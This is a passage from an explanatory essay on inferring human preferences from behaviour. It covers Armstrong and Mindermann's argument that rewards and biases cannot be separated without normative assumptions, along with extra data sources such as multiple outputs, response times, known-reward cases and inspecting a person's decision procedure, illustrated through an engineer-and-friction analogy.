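Armstrong and Mindermann think the observer's assumptions are of a different kind, which they call normative, meaning that no observation of behaviour could establish them. They connect their theorem with David Hume's argument that statements about what ought to be never follow from statements about what is without some further assumption. In their version, the person's behaviour is what is, and the reward function is what ought to be. People do judge one another's desires and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

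The theorem, however, covers a much narrower range of facts than Hume's argument. It concerns only policies, which leave out everything that happens inside a person's head. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, another Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house and can lose only if he has the two remaining tens. He has been betting with great confidence, but she calls. She may want to win his money, and have called because the cards make her likely to win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have called because his confidence convinced her that she would lose. The two rewards are exact opposites and lead to the same action, but through different steps. Someone who could read her decision procedure might see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when they are high or low.

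This supports an opposing view, that wants are ordinary facts about minds. Saying that the man outside the betting shop wants money describes him without recommending that he get it. Hume's gap would then lie between "he wants money" and "the machine ought to help him get it", and the observer's whole problem would be factual. Psychologists could investigate his biases much as the engineer investigates friction, for instance by asking him what he thinks his odds are. Theories that assume people make the best use of limited computing power might also predict which biases to expect.

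Armstrong and Mindermann anticipate parts of this reply. Reading Alice's procedure helps only if a variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled. Theories of limited computation might supply a prior over planners, but only by assuming that people's goals are roughly those that evolution selected for, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann reject. They also point out that we rely on many normative assumptions when we work out what someone wants by watching them in other situations. The man's stated odds, for example, are evidence only if he is trying to answer truthfully.

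The last objection is weaker than it seems. The engineer also has to assume that her thermometer works, and nobody calls that assumption normative. Whether the man overestimates his chances looks like a factual question, even if answering it requires assumptions about how people talk. The same is true of how much weight Alice gives to the future in the paperwork example.

But suppose psychologists settle every such question and confirm that Alice halves the value of anything in the future and that the benefit is 1.5. An hour of paperwork still feels like −0.25 to her in the morning, and it is worth +0.5 if we weigh present and future equally. If we choose +0.5, we treat her impatience as a mistake, and if we choose −0.25, we treat it as part of what she wants. No further fact about her brain would tell us which to choose, and here Hume's argument does apply. The engineer's choice about the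 drive belt has the same logical form, but she can report both efficiencies and let the reader pick, whereas a machine that acts for Alice has to either do the paperwork or leave it undone.

Assuming a form for the error therefore also works for behaviour, and it is the more useful of the two assumptions. Research on human biases can support the form and often estimate its parameters, but somebody still has to decide which departures from rational planning count as errors. Assuming that the error is small works for behaviour only when there are few enough possible rewards that each affects behaviour in a distinct way. Even then, it suits people whose mistakes are small, and an observer who wants to help Alice in the mornings can't assume that hers are.

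## Adding data of a different kind

The engineer had to know how friction behaves at low effort to find the true efficiency, and the observer had to know the form of Alice's bias to find the true benefit of her paperwork. They couldn't have learned this from more data of the same kind, but they might from a new kind of measurement. If the two unknowns affect the new measurement differently from the old one, a change in one may no longer hide a change in the other.

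### Several outputs that share a parameter

Arendt, Apley and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Identifiability in Model Calibration Using Multiple Responses*, apply this idea to engineering models whose parameters can't be identified from a single output. They measure several outputs that depend on the same calibration parameters and analyse them together.

Suppose the engineer's machine drives a second shaft, geared so that its ideal output is θx/2 instead of θx. If each shaft can lose any amount of work regardless of how much the other loses, measuring the second shaft's output doesn't help determine the efficiency, because every efficiency still fits both outputs perfectly.

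She makes progress if she knows how the two losses are related. Suppose both shafts lose the same amount, so that at an effort of 4 they deliver 2.17 and 0.87 units of work. The loss cancels when she subtracts the second from the first, so she doesn't need to know how friction grows with effort. The difference of 1.30 is half the efficiency times 4, which gives an efficiency of 0.65.

If she is wrong about the losses, she may find out. Suppose the extra shaft loses half as much as the original. It then delivers 1.08 at an effort of 4, and the same subtraction gives an efficiency of 0.54. At an effort of 1 it gives 0.62. Efficiency shouldn't depend on effort, so she would know that the losses aren't equal. But if the two losses differed by a fixed share of the effort, she would get the same wrong efficiency at every effort and wouldn't notice the error.

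With a Gaussian process prior on each discrepancy, extra outputs narrow the posterior even when she knows of no such link, and this can mislead her. With unlimited readings of one output and a scale of 0.5, her estimate was 0.549 with a standard deviation of 0.12. If she measures 25 shafts, all with an ideal output of θx and the same friction, and treats their discrepancies as independent, the standard deviation falls to 0.024. But every shaft loses work to friction, so the errors don't average out and the estimate stays at 0.549, which is now four standard deviations below the true value.

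Some outputs are therefore much more useful than others. *A Preposterior Analysis to Predict Identifiability in Experimental Calibration of Computer Models* describes how to predict, after running the simulator but before doing the experiment, how well the experiment will identify the parameters. Any such prediction requires assumptions about the discrepancies, because nobody has measured them yet.

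An observer can also compare what people do with what they approve of, as Sammy Martin suggested in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. If the same preferences lie behind both, any difference between them must come from bias. Suppose Alice says on Sunday that an hour of paperwork is worth +0.5 to her, but on the morning itself it feels like −0.25. The observer then knows that the biases in her actions and her approval differ by 0.75. He can't tell how much of that comes from impatience in the morning and how much from wanting to sound diligent on Sunday. Martin expected that someone would still need to tell the observer what counts as a bias, though perhaps less often.

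### How long a choice takes

The time a person takes to choose is another output that is easy to record. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use it to deal with noise in choices. People often choose differently when they face the same options again. Economists usually explain this by assuming that the value a person puts on each option fluctuates around an average, and they treat the average as the person's preference.

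A man who chooses A over B three times in four may still value B more on average. Suppose A seems better to him by 1 on three occasions out of four, and B seems better by 7 on the fourth. On average, he then values B more by 1. Choices alone can't rule this out unless the analyst assumes something about the shape of the noise in his valuations, which nobody can observe. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this well known but rarely stated.

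They assume instead that people decide faster when the difference between the options is larger. The man in this example would then take B quickly and A slowly, so the explanation fails if he is in fact slow whenever he takes B. To state the condition exactly, let p be the share of his choices that go to A. Let F_A(t) be the share of his A choices that he makes within time t, and define F_B(t) in the same way. If

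F_B(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] F_A(t) for every t,

then he values A at least as much as B, whatever the noise looks like.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows why. Among all his choices, quick choices of B are never more common than equally quick choices of A. Quick choices come from large differences, so large differences in favour of B are never more common than equally large ones in favour of A. The average difference therefore can't favour B.

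If the noise is symmetric, the observer can compare options that he has never seen the man choose between. Suppose the man picks the pub 80% of the time, whether the alternative is the betting shop or the cinema. He makes the fastest quarter of his pub choices within two seconds when the alternative is the betting shop, and within three seconds when it is the cinema. The pub's lead over the cinema must be smaller than its lead over the betting shop, so he prefers the cinema to the betting shop.

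The fastest quarter is the right group to look at because of the symmetry. The pub seems worse than the alternative 20% of the time, so it also seems better by more than twice its average lead 20% of the time. Those choices are a quarter of his pub choices, and they are the fastest quarter because he chooses faster when the lead is larger. The slowest of them takes as long as a choice with exactly twice the average lead. If he chooses the pub with some other probability p, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues replace the quarter with (1 − p)/p.

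The assumption about speed has good support in some settings. For example, people pick the larger of two numbers faster when the numbers are further apart. The evidence is weaker for preferences. Some of the cited studies estimated the differences between options from people's choices by assuming a standard form of noise, the kind of assumption response times were meant to replace.

### Response times in preference learning

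Developers often train AI systems on human judgements about which of two outputs is better. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, add the time each judgement takes. They use a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates at a rate r, the difference in reward between the two outputs, with random fluctuations on top. The person chooses when the total reaches 1 or −1. If Y is the choice, counted as 1 or −1, and T is the time taken, then

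r = (average of Y) / (average of T).

The table works out the model's predictions for three reward differences.

| Reward difference | Chooses the better output | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

An analyst who sees only choices has to distinguish a difference of 3 from one of 4 by counting mistakes, which occur about once in 400 choices for the first and once in 3,000 for the second. The average response times differ by a quarter, which is much easier to detect. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error of a choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially with response times added. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise found that response times help most when preferences are strong.

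*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that must adapt to a new person from a few examples. It proves that a model can't do this for every possible reward when given only choices, and that adding response times removes this limitation if people's decisions follow a drift-diffusion process.

These results depend heavily on that model of the person. Sawarni and colleagues note that reading time can vary with the text, so someone may be slow because the text was long. They designed their method so that small errors in the assumed reading time have little effect. But their benchmarks were synthetic or semi-synthetic, so they are a better test of the statistics than of whether people decide this way.

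Response times also reveal only how an option feels to the person choosing. Working feels the same to Alice whether she undervalues the future or underestimates the effort, so a drift-diffusion model would predict the same choices and the same response times in both cases. Response times wouldn't expose the reversed pair either, because someone who reliably picks what he hates could choose just as quickly as someone who picks what he likes.

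An observer could still rule out some planners this way. If he assumes that people act on habit at the same speed whatever is at stake, he can distinguish a man who always goes into the betting shop from one who weighs the odds each time. Response times have a more direct use in surveys. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) reports that its method for analysing participants' response times also measures biases in their answers. But these are biases in how people answer questions, not in how they pursue what they want.

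Response time is a counterpart to the engineer's extra shaft, and it handles random error well. The observer can use it to infer how strongly Alice leans towards or away from her paperwork without knowing the exact form of the noise, but he still can't tell how much of that leaning is a mistake.

### Learning from a case with a known answer

The engineer could also look for a machine whose efficiency she already knows. If a reference machine has an efficiency of 0.65 and delivers 2.17 units of work at an effort of 4, it loses 0.43 units to friction. She can measure this loss at every effort and use it to correct her readings from other machines.

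Suppose another machine delivers 3.00 units at an effort of 4. If she ignores friction, she gets an efficiency of 0.75. If she adds back the 0.43 units, she gets 0.86, which is still below the true efficiency of 0.90 because this machine does more work and loses 0.60 units. She would have got 0.90 by carrying over the fraction lost, which is one sixth on both machines. But she could not have learned from the reference machine alone whether to carry over the amount or the fraction.

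The observer can do something similar by giving Alice small jobs for cash, some paid at once and some later. If he knows what the money is worth to her, he can infer how she plans from her choices. Suppose he finds that she gives later payments half their value. Her morning choices had established only that wB = 0.75, where w is the weight she gives the future and B is the benefit of the paperwork. With w = 0.5, he gets the correct benefit of 1.5 without watching her in the evenings.

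The observer has assumed that Alice treats paperwork as she treats cash. Suppose instead that in advance she weighs the benefit of paperwork at 0.9 of its full value. Her behavior in the mornings then implies a benefit of 0.83, so an hour of paperwork leaves her 0.17 worse off. The observer would still conclude that it was worth +0.5, and a machine that relied on his conclusion would make her worse off every day. He also needs to be right about the cash jobs. If Alice worked hard at them mainly to please him, he has misjudged her reward in the one case where he thought he knew it.

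Known rewards can show whether Alice maximises or minimises reward, which simplicity couldn't. If the observer knows that she wants more money and sees her usually take the larger sum, she isn't a minimiser. The reversed explanation of her paperwork then fails too, as long as she plans the same way in both settings. Without that condition, he could always propose a planner that maximises for cash and minimises for paperwork.

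### Learning a simulated person's biases

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn a person's biases instead of having a programmer specify them. They used simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that gave or took away reward. A move sometimes slipped sideways. Each simulated person had one of five biases or none.

- The naive discounter overvalues nearby rewards and doesn't expect to be tempted by them later.
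- The sophisticated discounter has the same weakness but foresees it, and takes detours around temptation.
- The myopic planner looks only a few steps ahead.
- The overconfident planner treats the likeliest result of each move as likelier than it is.
- The underconfident planner makes the opposite mistake.

Each also had a noisy version that sometimes chose worse actions at random, which made twelve simulated people in all.

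Shah and colleagues represented the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate a standard planning calculation. The calculation repeatedly updates the value of each square using the values of its neighbours. They could train the network to produce a person's behaviour from known rewards, and could also hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its output matched the behaviour.

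The known-rewards algorithm first trains the planner on 7,000 grids with known rewards, then uses it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The other algorithm has no known rewards and assumes that people are close to optimal. It trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, infers a first set of rewards, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

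They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows some of the results. The columns that assume an optimal or a noisily rational person also use the network, which was trained to imitate such a person. The last column replaces the network with an exact calculation for an optimal person.

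| Simulated person | Assumes optimal | Assumes noisily rational | Known rewards | Near-optimal start | Exact, assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Naive discounter, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

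On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one when both approaches used the same network. The algorithm given no rewards did almost as well as the one given some. Shah and colleagues think this is because most of their simulated people were close to optimal.

Without the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards became useless. Fitting the planner and rewards together earned 2.6% of the maximum on average, and adjusting them in turn earned −3.9%. Fitting them together was nevertheless the best method for predicting behaviour. On new grids with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's actions, while the exact calculation predicted only 25.7%. Several actions are often equally good, which lowers all the accuracy figures. Yet the rewards from the exact calculation earned 98.1% of the maximum for that person. Choosing between these methods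 by their predictive accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one with useless rewards.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy far outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases. When the person was optimal, the exact calculation earned 98.1%, while the learned planners earned 86 to 89%. The researchers recommend combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

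The averages seem to support a milder conclusion. The known-rewards algorithm gained about 10 points over the better of the two assumptions, and using the network lost about as many. A precise planner is a great advantage if it is roughly the right one, but the exact calculation did badly when its assumption was wrong, earning only 8.7% for an optimal person with noise.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple tasks and simulated people. They also call it a strong assumption that a person has the same biases across tasks, since people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of problem. In their tests, a machine can also score well by finding the best square and staying there, even if it misjudges all the others.

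Known cases help both the engineer and the observer, and they can correct systematic errors that response times do not correct. They work for behaviour too if the known case is similar enough to the new one. The engineer can check the similarity by opening both machines. The observer has less evidence of it, and if he is wrong about Alice's paperwork, his inference may have the wrong sign.

### Estimating one part first

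The known-rewards algorithm fits the planner, then keeps it fixed while inferring new rewards. Statisticians call this modular inference. The analyst estimates one part of the model from chosen data and stops later data from changing that estimate (known as blocking feedback), whereas in a full Bayesian analysis all the data can change every estimate.

Gardner, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *Learning model discrepancy*, use a similar two-stage procedure for simulators. They first draw many parameter values from a probability distribution and run the simulator at each. They then fit a Gaussian process that corrects each run to match the measurements, and take a weighted average of the results. The distribution can come from a separate experiment, from experts, or from a calibration method that doesn't fit a discrepancy curve. Gardner and colleagues write that separating the stages removes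 non-identifiability.

This claim is right only if the first stage brings in new information. Suppose the engineer has only her usual readings, taken at efforts between 0 and 4. In the first stage, she keeps every efficiency that leaves a typical error of at most 0.25 units, and these run from 0.46 to 0.67. In the second, she computes the discrepancy for each. At an effort of 4 it could be anything from +0.33 to −0.51, so she can't tell whether the real machine does better or worse than the ideal one. Her range of efficiencies comes from the tolerance she chose. The readings are still compatible with every efficiency, because changing the order of the calculation doesn't change which pairs of efficiency and discrepancy fit them.

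Blocking feedback is useful for a different reason. Suppose a laboratory fits the machine with nearly frictionless magnetic bearings and measures an efficiency of 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The engineer combines this with her 91 noiseless readings of the ordinary machine, from which she also estimates the scale of the discrepancy. Those readings alone gave an efficiency of about 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.003. A full Bayesian analysis would give a combined estimate of about 0.55, because the estimate from her readings is much more precise than the laboratory's. If she blocks feedback, she keeps the laboratory's correct value of 0.65 and uses her readings only to learn the discrepancy.

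Laboratory data identified the efficiency, and blocking feedback protected that result from a poor prior on the discrepancy. Similarly, the observer might fix Alice's weight on the future at the value he learned from the cash jobs, so that a poor model of her paperwork couldn't change it. He would still rely on the cash jobs for his information, and on Alice giving the future the same weight when she does paperwork.

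### Looking inside the machine

An engineer who can open the machine can measure the friction instead of inferring it from the work output, by putting the bearings in an insulated box and recording the heat they give off. If she finds 0.43 units of heat at an effort of 4, where the machine delivers 2.17 units of work, the ideal machine would have delivered 2.60. Dividing by the effort gives an efficiency of 0.65, from one pair of readings and without a prior on the shape of the friction curve.

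She still has to decide which heat to count. If her box also captures 0.20 units of heat from a wasteful drive belt, she gets an efficiency of 0.70. Under O'Hagan's definition, the belt is part of the machine, so she should leave its heat out. She can do this because she can see which part is the belt.

Knowing the source of the error can also improve the simulator. Gardner and colleagues treat the simulator as a closed box and add a correction to its output. But if the analyst knows that the error affects an internal state and can change the equations, they advise modelling the error inside the simulator. For the machine, the engineer would add a friction term for the bearings, and could reuse that term for another machine with the same bearings.

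### Looking inside the person

Armstrong and Mindermann write the two explanations of their poker player, Alice, as short programs. If she wants Bob's money, her program calls when her chance of winning, judged from the cards, is above one half. If she wants to flatter him by losing, it calls when that chance, judged from his behaviour, is below one half.

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading the program reveals what Alice wants only if its variables mean what their names suggest. Renaming the variable in the program based on Bob's behaviour "chance of losing" leaves every step of the calculation the same. But the reader would now conclude that Alice calls because she thinks she is unlikely to lose, so she wants the money after all and must have taken Bob's confidence for a bluff. They connect this with the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a symbol inside an agent comes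 to stand for something in the world.

For a poker program, a researcher could reasonably answer the question by showing Alice all the cards and watching the variable. If it goes to 1 when she can't lose and to 0 when she can't win, it represents her chance of winning. This assumes that Alice understands the cards, which few people would dispute. The question is harder to answer for a brain, because whatever serves as Alice's estimate may also do other things.

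In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong considers how much help an algorithm would need to sort the contents of a mind into preferences, beliefs and biases. In his optimistic scenario, people label a few examples, such as a case of anchoring labelled as a bias. The algorithm generalises from these and can then learn from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels. Without the labels, it could treat these texts as more behaviour to predict. Nothing would make it treat a psychologist's account of bias as true, just as we don't believe everything a dishonest politician says.

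In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, the labels don't generalise. The brain may use much of the same machinery for preferences and biases. He thinks that anchoring is formally very close to a matter of taste, and he notes that moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. An algorithm that learned from a few labelled examples might then sort those examples correctly and misclassify everything else. He argues that making the algorithm more intelligent wouldn't help, because the categories would be poorly defined.

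People understand one another's wants fairly well, so an algorithm might instead find the part of the brain that does this and copy it. Armstrong replies that this part may be just as tangled up with everything else, and that the algorithm would need some understanding of people to recognise it. His reply shows that copying could fail, but he gives no evidence about how tangled the brain is. Researchers could test how many labels an algorithm would need.

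Looking inside is the most powerful of these measurements for the engineer, and it gives the observer evidence that no record of behaviour contains. A researcher who could read the paperwork-hating Alice's planning might find that she expects the work to take an hour but discounts its benefit by half, which would rule out that she underestimates the effort. But to use this result as the engineer uses the heat from the bearings, the researcher must also decide whether her impatience is a bias, like friction, or one of her preferences, like a belt that belongs to the machine.
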